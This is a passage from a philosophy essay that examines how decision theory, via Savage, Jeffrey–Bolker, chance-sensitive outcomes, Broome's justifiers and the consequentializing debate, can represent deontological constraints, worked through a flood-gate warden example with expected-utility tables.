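The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Savage replied that impossible acts "serve something like construction lines in geometry", and that people can say whether such acts would be attractive even if they are never available. He also suggested that a consequence is ultimately an experience, which would have the same value whatever state of the world produced it. Richard Bradley discusses the exchange in *Justifying Bayesianism*,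 a chapter of a book draft.

Bradley finds neither reply convincing. People generally prefer being amused to being saddened, but not when a close friend has just died, so even the value of an experience can depend on the state of the world. Bradley's example for impossible acts is life insurance. Being paid while alive is very different from being paid while dead, so the outcome has to specify which, and "paid and dead" cannot happen in a state in which one is alive. Bradley doubts that rationality requires someone to have the same preference between "paid and alive" and "paid and dead" in every state, including those in which they are dead.

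Treating consequences as experiences is especially unhelpful for constraints. A warden who never finds out whether anyone was in the channel has the same experiences either way, but the constraint forbids killing people even if the killer never learns of it.

James Dreier defends the appeal to imagination. In his view, we can ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying home after turning down Rome, and his answer shows whether his preferences are reasonable. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice, but because she feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed home. Her choices seem just as reasonable, although nothing suggests that she would prefer staying home after turning down Rome over mountaineering. Mamou concludes that imagined preferences can be evidence that someone is rational, but cannot establish it.

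This objection doesn't directly undermine Savage's theorem, which only requires people to have the preferences, not to justify their choices with them. But if closing the gate would kill nobody, a warden asked to imagine killing someone by closing it will probably change the example, perhaps by imagining a different person in a different channel. The resulting preference may be about the wrong outcome.

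### What the impossible acts are for

If we leave out the impossible acts, we have only the warden's preferences among the four possible ones. Those preferences fit the numbers we started with, but they also fit quite different numbers.

| | Original numbers | Alternative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that closing would kill | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Utility of killing | −45 | −18 |
| Utility of safe rescue | 5 | 8 |
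| Utility of drowning | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of closing the gate | −5 | −5 |
| Expected utility of closing only if it is safe | 4 | 4 |
| Expected utility of closing only if it would kill | −9 | −9 |

Bradley points out that we can always change the probability of a state if we change the utilities of outcomes in that state to compensate. Usually this gives the same outcome different utilities in different states, which looks suspicious. Here no outcome gets two utilities, because the killing can occur in only one state and the safe rescue only in the other.

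The impossible acts would distinguish the two sets of numbers. One such act leads to a safe rescue in the state where closing would kill, and to drowning otherwise. With the original numbers, this act is worth only 0.2 × 5 = 1, while closing only if it is safe is worth 4. With the alternative numbers, both are worth 4. But no warden can choose between the two, because the first is impossible.

We can often also measure the risk with ordinary bets. We could offer the warden a choice between £10 if closing the gate would kill someone and £10 if it would not. A warden who thinks the risk is 0.2 will choose the second bet, and one who thinks it is 0.5 will be indifferent. Further bets can measure the risk more precisely. If it is 0.2, and closing only if it would kill has an expected utility of −9, then killing must have a utility of −9/0.2 = −45.

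This makes it plausible that a theorem like Savage's could do without most constant acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu proved in 2018 that two distinct constant acts are enough for essentially the same result. Winning £10 and winning nothing might be suitable, since neither describes what the warden did with the gate. We still have to assume that £10 is worth the same whether or not someone is in the channel. Bradley points out that state neutrality guarantees only that outcomes are ranked the same way in every state, not that the differences in value between them are the same.

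Another approach is to define acts on only some of the states. Fishburn's review of expected-utility theories lists one such theory, by Luce and Krantz (1971), which uses conditional acts. "Killing" could then be the result of an act defined only on states in which closing the gate would kill, so we would not need to say what "killing" would mean in the other states.

### Prizes that include their own odds

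Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has a similar problem, even though it contains no states. It allows lotteries that assign any probability to any outcome. But no lottery can assign a probability of 100 percent to the outcome "death after a 5 percent risk", because the risk would then have been 100 percent.

Suppose the outcomes are "I ran a 0.2 risk and killed someone" and "I ran a 0.2 risk and killed no one". If a coin toss decides whether the warden gets to close the gate, the overall chance of the first outcome could be 0.1. But it can never be more than 0.2, and the second outcome is always four times as likely as the first.

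This is why we could not tell from the warden's choices whether the warden was subtracting 50 for the killing or 10 for the risk. A lottery with equal chances of the two outcomes would distinguish these, since the expected loss would be 25 if the loss is for the killing and 10 if it is for the risk. The theory requires preferences about this lottery, but the lottery contradicts the description of its prizes. Using money to measure the warden's probabilities doesn't help, because the probabilities of the two outcomes are always in the same proportion.

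### Acts as propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms in the 1960s, has no separate categories of acts, states and outcomes. All three are propositions, which we can think of as sets of possible worlds. An act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by how probable each would be if A were true:

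V(A) = Σ P(w given A) × V(w)

Strictly, the weights are conditional probabilities: how probable the agent considers each world on learning A. If the warden closes the gate, the relevant possibilities are the killing and the safe rescue, so

V(close) = 0.2 × (−45) + 0.8 × 5 = −5.

Leaving the gate open has a desirability of 0, so the warden should leave it open, as before. "I kill someone by closing the gate" is one way for "I close the gate" to be true. "I kill someone by closing the gate and I leave the gate open" is a contradiction. Jeffrey excludes contradictions from the preference ordering, so the warden needs no preferences about impossible acts.

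Bolker's version of the theory has no ultimate outcomes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so the desirability of the swim depends on how likely these are. We can likewise divide the killing further, according to who the victim was or whether the warden had been warned. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) say in *Counterfactual Desirability* that such divisions never change the recommendation, whereas in Savage's theory the recommendation may depend on how finely we describe the problem.

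The Bolker–Jeffrey theory relies mainly on the averaging axiom. Under this axiom, if two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other" ranks between them, and if they are equally good, it is as good as each of them. Closing the gate must therefore rank between killing someone by closing it and closing it safely. Broome explains that averaging is much weaker than the independence axiom for lotteries, because each proposition keeps its own probability. To use independence, we may have to imagine a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather, while the Bolker–Jeffrey theory lets people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what.

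Even so, averaging rules out infinite disvalues. If killing were infinitely bad, "I kill someone by closing the gate or I leave the gate open" would be just as bad as the killing, instead of ranking above it. So Jeffrey's theory offers no new way to make a constraint absolute.

Another axiom, impartiality, lets us test whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. We combine each with the same third proposition, which must be better or worse than both, and see whether the agent is indifferent between the combinations. The axiom requires the result to be the same whichever third proposition we use. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it." Together with completeness, transitivity and continuity, and given a rich enough set of propositions, the two axioms imply that the agent's preferences maximize desirability relative to some probability function.

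### Chances that can be valued

In this framework a risk can be part of an outcome without contradiction. Stefánsson and Bradley pair each possible world with a probability distribution that specifies the objective chances. "I kill someone, and the chance that I would was 0.2" is then a proposition like any other, and someone can value it differently from the same killing with a chance of 0.9. They give the example of Ann, a mountaineer who doesn't want to die but would find climbing much less worthwhile without the danger. An equally exciting simulated climb would not satisfy her, so they argue that she values facing the risk and not just the feelings it produces.

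If the warden's degrees of belief match the known chances, the desirability of closing the gate at a chance of 0.2 is

0.2 × V(kill, chance 0.2) + 0.8 × V(kill no one, chance 0.2).

Stefánsson and Bradley's formal argument about Chance Neutrality starts from this equation. If past chances don't matter, we can delete "chance 0.2" from both terms to get von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula. Otherwise, both terms can vary with the chance, and the warden can disvalue the risk as well as the killing.

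| | Kill someone, chance 0.2 | Kill no one, chance 0.2 | Close the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disvalue of 50 for the killing | −45 | 5 | −5 |
| Disvalue of 10 for the risk | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The two wardens would still make the same choices, but they have different preferences. The first would rather learn that they had closed the gate and killed no one than that they had left it open, while the second would rather learn that they had left it open. Nobody can choose both to run a risk and to have it turn out well, but that can happen, and people often have preferences about such things.

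These are objective chances. If the warden doesn't know whether someone is in the channel, the chance of killing them may already be 1 or 0, even if the warden reasonably estimates it at 0.2. To apply the method to this kind of ignorance, we would need propositions about the warden's evidence or beliefs instead.

Including chances in outcomes can also prevent a simple principle from applying. Bradley, in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, argues that if two acts have the same two possible outcomes, we should choose the one with the higher chance of the better outcome. Suppose the warden can save the same five people by closing either of two gates, with a 0.1 risk of killing someone at the first and 0.2 at the second. The principle seems to favour closing the first. But if the outcomes include the risks, the two acts have no outcomes in common, and the principle doesn't apply unless we first decide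 to ignore the difference in risk.

Bradley and Stefánsson recognize that adding features to outcomes can make decision theory trivial. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, they discuss a hospital with one kidney and two equally needy patients, Ann and Bob. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either patient. Calling the outcome of the toss "fair" could explain this preference, but Bradley and Stefánsson want to know what makes it fair, so they add propositions about what would have happened otherwise. If Ann gets the kidney after a coin toss, it is also true that Bob would have got it if the coin had landed the other way.

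This explains more than a label does. It also limits what we may add to an outcome, and the preferences must still satisfy Bolker's axioms. But those axioms don't rule out any of the earlier penalty functions for risk, because averaging holds for any finite values we assign to pairs of worlds and chances.

### What Jeffrey's theory leaves open

Preferences determine a unique probability function in Savage's theory, but usually not in Jeffrey's. Suppose the warden is as likely to close the gate as to leave it open. The following two sets of numbers then give the same preference ordering over the three outcomes and every combination of them formed with "or". Both scales set drowning at 0 and safe rescue at 5.

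| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the warden closes the gate | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Risk of killing someone if the warden closes it | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| Desirability of killing | −45 | −345 |
| Desirability of safe rescue | 5 | 5 |
| Desirability of drowning | 0 | 0 |
| Desirability of closing the gate | −5 | −6.05 |

Killing someone lowers desirability by 50 in the first set and by 350 in the second, where the lower risk compensates for the difference. The sets also differ on whether closing the gate is as likely as leaving it open. Including more propositions would not make the probabilities unique, provided that none of them is much worse than the killing. Broome notes that the probabilities become unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit, but preferences of that kind are hard to describe in ordinary terms.

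This is a serious problem for constructivists, who can use only preferences to determine the warden's numbers. Realists can also use the warden's evidence about the channel to establish that the risk is 0.2. James Joyce accepts that preferences alone don't determine what someone believes, and suggests adding axioms about which propositions the agent considers more probable. Bradley has shown that adding "if" sentences to the set of propositions also makes the probabilities unique.

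The warden must also have preferences about propositions such as "I close the gate or I leave it open". The desirability of this proposition depends on how likely the warden is to do each, and with the first set of numbers it is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0 = −2.5. Isaac Levi objected to assigning probabilities to one's own acts while deciding between them, and it seems odd for the warden to predict a choice that is still the warden's to make. Savage's theory doesn't need such probabilities, since its states are independent of what the agent does.

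The most disputed feature of Jeffrey's theory is that it treats an act as evidence. Broome discusses a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose your twin has a 0.9 probability of doing whatever you do. Being nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and being nasty has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty. Most people therefore think that a self-interested person should be nasty. Causal decision theorists agree, and replace the probability of an outcome given the act with the probability that the outcome would occur if you performed the act.

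The same disagreement can arise at the flood gate. Suppose that tired wardens are more likely to close the gate, and also more likely to have forgotten that they sent someone into the channel. Before deciding, the warden thinks there is a 0.05 probability that someone is there, but it would be 0.2 given that the warden closes the gate. Jeffrey's formula gives 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −5, so the warden should leave it open. A causal theorist will point out that closing the gate doesn't put anyone in the channel, and calculate 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. (A warden who notices being tired, or being inclined to close the gate, may raise the probability to 0.2 before acting, in which case the two theories agree.)

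Broome responds to the twins by treating Jeffrey's theory as an account of how good things are rather than of what to do. On this reading, you would be pleased to learn that you were going to be nice, because your twin probably would be too. This works well for his purposes, but a constraint is a rule about what to do, so anyone representing one can't leave decisions out. But they can combine the causal theorist's probabilities with Jeffrey's propositions. To evaluate closing the gate, the warden still considers only worlds in which the warden closes it, so the outcomes can include the killing without the warden needing a preference about killing someone by leaving the gate open.

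## When two outcomes may be treated as different

Jeffrey's propositions can describe a death in as much detail as we like, including who caused it, how likely it was and what day of the week it happened. The axioms don't restrict which of these details someone may care about. In the early 1990s Broome argued that without some limit on which details count, even transitivity, the simplest axiom, rules out no preferences. He also argued that any limit strong enough to change this must involve a judgement about what is worth caring about.

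### Maurice and the two apples

Maurice can explain each preference in his cycle, as Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, recounts. Cities bore him, so he would rather stay home than visit Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But turning it down just to stay home would be cowardly, he thinks, while turning it down for Rome is cultured. If ≻ stands for a preference, we have

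home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

Now let "home" be two outcomes, depending on what Maurice turned down:

home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

No outcome appears twice, so the cycle is gone.

Sen's polite guest can also have cyclic preferences. In a version Mamou discusses, a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the apples you politely take the small one. Sen distinguishes culmination outcomes, which are only the end results, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include how the results came about. The fruit you end up with is a culmination outcome, and your preferences over such outcomes form a cycle. "I eat the small apple, having left the big one for my friend" and "five live and I kill one" are both comprehensive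 outcomes.

The trouble is that this method works for any pattern of choices. Suppose someone chooses between every two options in some set. For each pair *x* and *y*, we can replace *x* with "*x* when the alternative was *y*", and *y* with "*y* when the alternative was *x*". Three options become six outcomes, and ten become ninety. We then assign each new outcome 1 if the person chooses it, 0 if the person rejects it, and ½ if the person is indifferent. Each new outcome belongs to exactly one pair, so it gets only one number. Ranking the outcomes by number gives a complete and transitive order that agrees with every choice. Dietrich and List applied this device to moral theories, but it doesn't require the person to have a reason for any of the choices.

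Filipović's example of someone without good reasons is Herb, an investor who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He wants only a high return, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is also on offer. Splitting "Fiat" into two outcomes removes the cycle in Herb's preferences, just as splitting "home" did for Maurice.

### Broome's argument

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) criticizes a view of rationality named after David Hume. A Humean thinks that no preference is irrational in itself, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans, unlike extreme ones, add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. They think that if you prefer the result of one act to the result of another, and don't care about the acts themselves, you should not prefer the second act. They also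 think your preferences should satisfy consistency conditions such as transitivity, which most people take decision theory to spell out.

Mamou reconstructs the argument in steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational, yet his preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering are intransitive.
3. We can remove the conflict by splitting "home" into two outcomes.
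4. If we may always split outcomes in this way, transitivity excludes no pattern of choices.
5. To prevent this, we must either refuse to count some differences as making two outcomes, or hold that rationality sometimes requires indifference between two outcomes.
6. A Humean can accept neither restriction.
7. So a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

Both restrictions in the fifth step have the same effect. If nothing could justify a preference between the two ways of staying home, Maurice is irrational under either restriction. The first treats the two ways of staying home as a single outcome, so the original cycle returns. The second lets them remain two outcomes but requires Maurice to be indifferent between them. His other preferences and transitivity violate this requirement, because they imply that he prefers staying home when the alternative is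 Rome to staying home when the alternative is mountaineering.

Broome uses "justifier" to mean a difference that can justify a preference. He says we should treat outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a justifier. Herb presumably has no justifier, but Maurice has one if it really is cowardly to stay home when he could go mountaineering, because the cowardice makes staying home worse.

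The argument depends mostly on the sixth step. Transitivity never rules out a preference taken by itself, since someone who violates it could fix this by changing any of several preferences. But a requirement to be indifferent between two outcomes rules out preferring either one, whatever else the person prefers. It amounts to a claim that the difference between them isn't worth caring about, and a Humean thinks that reason doesn't determine what is worth caring about.

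This conclusion suits Broome, who does not think decision theory has to be about preferences. In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), he proposes applying the formal theory to betterness, which he thinks satisfies the axioms more closely than people's preferences do. A justifier is then a fact that makes one outcome better than another. According to *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, José Luis Bermúdez objects that such a theory cannot guide action because people cannot use betterness itself in practical reasoning. But people can at least reason with their beliefs about what is better, and a moral theory is partly a set of such beliefs.

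### Taking the description as given

Mamou defends the moderate Humean by denying the sixth step. In his view, decision theory starts from a description of the problem and assumes that it includes everything relevant that the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational if he says the description with three outcomes is complete, but not if he says the one with four is, and he can't say both. A separate theory of representation determines which description is right, so a Humean can accept limits on redescription without claiming that they come from decision theory.

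An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows why the two questions are separate. A disease threatens 600 people, and most people prefer a programme that will save 200 for certain to one with a one in three chance of saving everyone. But when the first programme is described as one under which 400 people will die, and the second as a one in three chance that nobody will, most people choose the second. Decision theorists usually call this inconsistent. Mamou points out that to do so they must assume that "200 are saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome for the people choosing, which the axioms can't establish.

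The division of labour is sensible, but it moves Broome's problem to an earlier stage without solving it. Herb passes if the theory of representation allows any description that the agent sincerely offers. The only ground for rejecting his description is that he shouldn't care what else was on offer. Mamou concedes that an argument against Humeans might still succeed at this earlier stage.

Moving from Savage to Jeffrey doesn't help either, even though finer descriptions never change a proposition's desirability in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose that staying home is worth 10 to Maurice if it isn't cowardly and 0 if it is, and that Rome is worth 6 and mountaineering 4. If he thinks he is equally likely to be offered either trip, staying home is worth 5. Once someone offers him Rome, staying home is worth 10 and he stays, but once someone offers him mountaineering, staying home is worth 0 and he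 goes. These values are consistent, but the corresponding values for Herb would be too. Mamou agrees that Jeffrey's theory leaves Maurice's rationality open.

### What the agent actually cares about

Philip Pettit thinks decision theory needs help from everyday psychology. On his view, as Mamou presents it, people want things because of their properties. Suppose John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but his mother hopes to spend the evening with him and will be disappointed. One property of going attracts him and another repels him, and a theory that mentions only the prospect of going leaves this out. On this view, we should therefore distinguish outcomes by the properties that motivate people, which explains why cowardice belongs in Maurice's outcomes. But everyday psychology covers silly motives as well as sensible ones, so we can learn from it that Herb minds seeing Fiat next to Volkswagen,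 but not whether he has any reason to.

Dreier offers a stricter test in *Rational preference*. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying home because he cares how the one choice relates to the other. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, or noticed and didn't care, they are irrational. If he does care, he should also be able to say how he would rank mountaineering against staying home without the cowardice.

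Mamou's case of Mauricette, who feels homesick only in Rome, was meant to show that a rational person could fail this test. Another character, Alanis, passes it for the wrong reason. She makes the same choices as Mauricette and is homesick in the same way, but she also happens to prefer turning down Rome and staying home over going mountaineering. Dreier tests Maurice for this preference, but in Alanis it has nothing to do with why her choices form a cycle. Dreier could ask about more of her preferences, but Mamou thinks it implausible to expect people to examine so many impossible choices before they may describe their own options.

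Filipović objects that Herb can pass too, since he can sincerely prefer buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault to buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. A Humean can reply that Fiat shares will earn the same whatever else was on offer, so if Herb cares only about his return, he is choosing bad means to his own end, which moderate Humeans already forbid. This reply fails if Herb also cares about the alternatives for their own sake.

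Still, Dreier's test excludes people whose preference cycles are oversights, and it would exclude more if, as Weirich thinks, an aversion can have a definite strength apart from the choices it explains. But it gives no grounds for criticizing someone who sincerely cares about something pointless. Whether that is a defect depends on whether one agrees with Hume.

In *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998), Jean Hampton blames expected utility theory instead of the way outcomes are described. She argues that people violate some of its axioms in ways that seem quite reasonable, and that the theory fails because it is "too consequentialist" in structure. Someone who agrees with her might say that Maurice objects to a way of choosing, and that we distort his objection by treating it as a feature of what he gets, like the quietness of a hotel. Many people who refuse to kill would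 describe their refusal similarly. We can still write the refusal into an outcome, but succeeding is weak evidence that the outcome was what they cared about.

### Filipović's dilemma

Filipović argues that no rule for distinguishing outcomes will be satisfactory. Suppose Maurice has a different reason for choosing mountaineering over staying home. If he stayed home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. We could say that feeling silly justifies a preference if it made staying home worse. But it is hard to tell whether it does without first deciding whether Maurice may reasonably prefer to avoid feeling silly. And if his feeling silly counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred shouldn't.

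This difficulty arises whenever the agent's own concerns determine which differences count. The agent uses the same concerns first to define the outcomes and then to rank them, so the two steps will hardly ever conflict. Forbidding descriptions that merely mention the alternatives would not help much, because Herb could still say that he distrusts Italian firms when they compete with German ones, given the two countries' relations in the Second World War.

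If something other than the agent's concerns determines which differences count, we need another theory to specify what it is. That theory will often depend on context, because what counts as cowardly varies between societies. Two people with the same preferences and reasons could then differ in rationality. Filipović also asks why people should obey a rule that requires them to ignore something they care about. The requirement that preferences be transitive under the correct description is much less obvious than the simple requirement that they be transitive, which sounds like a law of thought.

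The second horn is less of a problem, though, for someone representing a moral theory. A theory that forbids killing already includes claims about what people should care about, and its defenders, unlike a Humean, were never trying to stay neutral about that. They can answer Filipović's question by saying that the ignored differences don't matter morally. The axioms then still test whether choices are consistent with the theory's view of what matters, though many decision theorists hoped they would do more.

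Filipović proposes dividing outcomes less finely. "Home" should be one outcome, because Maurice can end up there whatever his other options were. Maurice's preferences are then intransitive, and Filipović concludes that rationality doesn't require transitivity in every kind of choice. A person who thinks an option acceptable can take it without looking for one that beats every alternative.

Filipović's proposal can accommodate some moral constraints. It allows an outcome to include its history, provided that the history doesn't depend on which alternatives were available. For example, a hundred dollars that you stole is a different outcome from a hundred dollars that someone gave you. "Five live and I kill one" also meets this condition, but "home instead of Rome" does not, because it refers to an alternative that was available.

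### One death, five descriptions

Suppose a person in the channel dies. We can add that the warden killed the person, that the warden did it just now, that the death followed a 10 percent risk, that the warden had declined another offer, or that it was a Tuesday. To apply Broome's rule, we ask whether each addition could justify a preference when everything else is the same.

Every constraint requires adding "by me" to the description of an outcome. Broome's connection between justifiers and goodness makes this addition harder to defend, because goodness that is the same for everyone gives Hans no reason to prefer that Jens be the killer instead of him. The defender has to say that some justifiers apply only to particular people. This seems reasonable. Nobody thinks parents irrational for preferring that their own child be rescued, and Abe's responsibility for his own promises is a similar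 reason. Broome's rule, as worded, requires only that a preference be rational, so it allows such reasons.

Many people will also want to include "now" in the description of an outcome. They think the warden must not kill one person today even to avoid killing two tomorrow, but if outcomes record only how many people the warden kills in total, killing today has the better outcome. The best reason to add "now" is that today's killing is the only one the warden is currently deciding whether to commit. But the two people in danger tomorrow have as strong a claim not to be killed as the one in danger today. "Now" is therefore harder to justify if constraints are based on the claims of victims than if they are based on the agent's responsibility for what the agent is doing.

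Lazar's arguments about disrespect and security give grounds for adding the 10 percent risk to the description of the outcome. Opponents can appeal to Chance Neutrality, which requires indifference to past chances. If the warden must be indifferent between killing someone after a 10 percent risk and killing someone after a 90 percent risk, a killing must have the same disvalue at every probability. If the warden must also be indifferent to risks that don't result in a killing, the expected disvalue of a risk must be proportional to its probability. Expected utility theory can then no longer fit every attitude to risk. So whether the theory restricts the warden's attitude to risk depends on a dispute about what victims can complain of.

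A declined offer matters only because of what was offered. If the warden declined a boat that could have saved the five people without endangering anyone, the death in the channel was avoidable, and the victim has a complaint that other victims lack. Declining a better-paid job makes no such difference. The preference in the first case is justified because the death was unnecessary, and an outcome could include that fact without mentioning offers. This matters because an agent who may treat every refusal as a relevant difference can excuse almost any series of trades.

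The day of the week alone does not justify treating two outcomes as different. If the warden had promised not to touch the gate on Tuesdays, the relevant difference would be that touching it on a Tuesday breaks a promise. Breaking a promise about Wednesdays would matter just as much.

Expected utility theory regains some force if two outcomes can't be treated as different just because they happen on different days of the week. The theory can then count against a warden who, with five lives at stake and a 0.05 risk of killing someone each time, closes the gate on Mondays and leaves it open on Tuesdays.

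| | Disvalue of a killing | Expected utility of closing the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 50 | 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 |
| Tuesday | 150 | 5 − 0.05 × 150 = −2.5 |

If outcomes on the two days count as different, this warden maximizes expected utility. If the warden must be indifferent to the day, a killing has the same disvalue on both. Closing the gate on Monday requires that disvalue to be below 100, and leaving it open on Tuesday requires it to be above 100, so no disvalue is consistent with both choices.

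### Coherent by whose standard?

The rule that condemns the Tuesday warden can also be turned against constraints. Suppose a warden would rather see one person die because the gate jams than see five drown, but would rather see five drown than kill one person. Anyone who thinks that the cause of a death cannot justify a preference will see only two outcomes here, "one dies" and "five die", and will conclude that the warden prefers each to the other. A defender of constraints will see three:

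the gate jams and one dies ≻ five drown ≻ I kill one.

These preferences are consistent. The two critics can agree on everything the warden would choose and on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but still disagree about whether the warden is coherent.

Utilitarians need not take the harsher view. They can think that the warden is morally mistaken to let five people drown and still accept that it is rational to mind being a killer. Broome's rule requires only that a preference be rational, so two outcomes can count as different even if the moral theory that distinguishes them is false. The ethical judgement is then more lenient, but we still have to decide that people can reasonably care about whether they are the killer but not about whether it is Tuesday, and we can't derive this from the axioms.

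## Whether the encoded theory still explains what is wrong

Even if a warden may reasonably mind being the killer, the low utility of "I kill one" may not be why the warden must not kill. Many people who accept the constraint would say that this outcome ranks low because the killing is wrong. How much this matters depends on what the encoding is for.

### Three reasons for encoding a theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three motives for consequentializing. Earnest consequentializers, such as Portmore, want a theory they can believe. They find act-consequentialism compelling and hope to keep it while avoiding the utilitarian verdicts they dislike. Notational consequentializers, such as Dreier, think a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view in different words, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Pragmatic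 consequentializers, such as Lazar, need not believe the counterpart. They want to apply decision theory to it to find out what their own theory implies when the facts are uncertain.

Most objections affect only some of these projects.

| Objection | Earnest | Notational | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism has no special appeal | Yes | No | No |
| Some theories have no exact counterpart | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
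| The ranking is a gimmick | Only if nothing else supports it | No | No |
| The counterpart gives the wrong explanation | Yes | Yes, if explanations are part of a theory | No |
| "Has the best outcome" does not mean "ought to be done" | No | Yes | No |

An example of Frank Jackson's illustrates the last objection. If you raise both arms, something wonderful will happen. If you raise only the left, something dreadful will happen, and otherwise things will be all right. You could raise both, but you know that if you raise the left, you won't raise the right. Some philosophers conclude that you shouldn't raise your left arm. Others think you should, because doing so is part of the best thing you could do. Both groups rank the outcomes the same way but disagree about what you ought to do.

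In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Andrew Schroeder points out that the earnest and notational projects are incompatible. If "the best outcome" just means the one you should choose, it is true by definition that you may always bring about the best outcome, so this can't be a special attraction of consequentialism. And if a counterpart is the same theory as the original, it can't be more attractive.

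Schroeder also thinks deontologists can have good reasons not to call everything that matters "goodness". Nozick imagines a theory on which we must maximize the happiness of all living beings, but may never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss. The rule against sacrificing human beings classifies acts only as permitted or forbidden. It seems natural to call happiness a good and the rule a limit on how we may pursue it.

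The earnest project needs a counterpart that gives the right verdicts and keeps what is compelling about consequentialism without losing anything equally compelling. Someone who thinks acts are wrong because they violate principles nobody could reasonably reject may find that explanation more attractive than any explanation based on a ranking of outcomes. Schroeder doubts that either side could argue the other out of its preference.

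The pragmatic project needs the least, but it can still mislead. Suppose closing the gate would save forty people and certainly kill one. If each life saved counts for 1 and the killing counts for −50, closing the gate scores −10, 10 less than leaving it open. Failing to save ten people one could easily save also falls 10 short of the best option. Schroeder thinks acts that are wrong despite doing more good than the alternatives may form their own moral category and call for different responses from the people affected. Scoring acts with a single number makes this category easy to overlook.

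### Which explains which

E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made the explanatory objection long before anyone spoke of consequentializing. They argued that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad only because it is wrong. An earnest consequentializer reverses this order, holding that Abe must keep his promise because he ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it.

More cases won't settle who is right, because both sides expect the same verdicts. *Going Algorithmic* compares this to rival scientific theories that fit all the same observations. A Kantian can likewise copy utilitarianism's verdicts by holding that we treat people as ends in themselves exactly when we give everyone's interests equal weight in maximizing total utility. If matching verdicts made every theory consequentialist, they would also make many theories Kantian.

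Benjamin Sachs observes that deontologists can also accept that one may always bring about the outcome one ought to prefer, simply by adopting the consequentializer's ranking of outcomes. An earnest consequentializer therefore can't avoid the dispute by retreating to that claim. The distinctive claim is that acts are right or wrong *because of* our reasons for preferring their outcomes.

Portmore defends this claim by arguing that whenever we act intentionally, we aim to make the world go a certain way, even if our only aim is to perform the act. So it is natural to think that our reasons for acting come from our reasons for wanting the world to go that way. On this view, the deontologist has the explanation backwards.

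Christopher Howard (not the Howard who defends first-personal outcomes) objects that this makes constraints self-indulgent. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard argues that your reason to refuse should be the value of the person you would kill, not your preference not to be a killer. As the encyclopedia presents it, Portmore replies that this preference can come from the victim's value. People deserve respect, so you ought to prefer not to use one of them as a mere means, and killing is wrong because you ought to prefer this.

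This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it doesn't show that the preference is a necessary step. If respect for the victim can give you a reason to prefer not killing, it is unclear why it can't directly give you a reason not to kill. The strongest evidence would come from cases where duty and preference seem to diverge. Perhaps you ought to turn in your daughter to the police, and yet ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't. The encyclopedia accepts that an earnest consequentializer must give up one of these judgements, which a deontologist doesn't have to do.

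### Killing and producing a death

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that the earnest project undermines its own motive. According to Muñoz, consequentialism seems compelling because we think of acting as producing outcomes. If that is all an action is, it is hard to see what could make it wrong except a bad outcome. But to forbid killing one person to save five, the consequentializer must say that killing is worse than letting die even when the effects are the same.

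Muñoz imagines a villain who can make people vanish at will, without moving. In one case, five people are about to vanish, and the villain saves them by making a sixth vanish. In another, all six are about to vanish, and the villain, who can save either the five or the one, saves the five. In both cases, one person vanishes and five survive. If the first act is worse, the reason must lie in the situation the villain was responding to, where the sixth person was under no threat.

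Muñoz calls a reason responsive when it depends on facts about the situation rather than on the good that would result. Reasons for belief are like this. A bribe to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 is no reason to think it true, however much good the belief would do. Once we allow that reasons for action can also depend on such facts, for example a person's right not to be killed, we lose the idea that made consequentialism compelling, which is that producing the best outcome can't be wrong.

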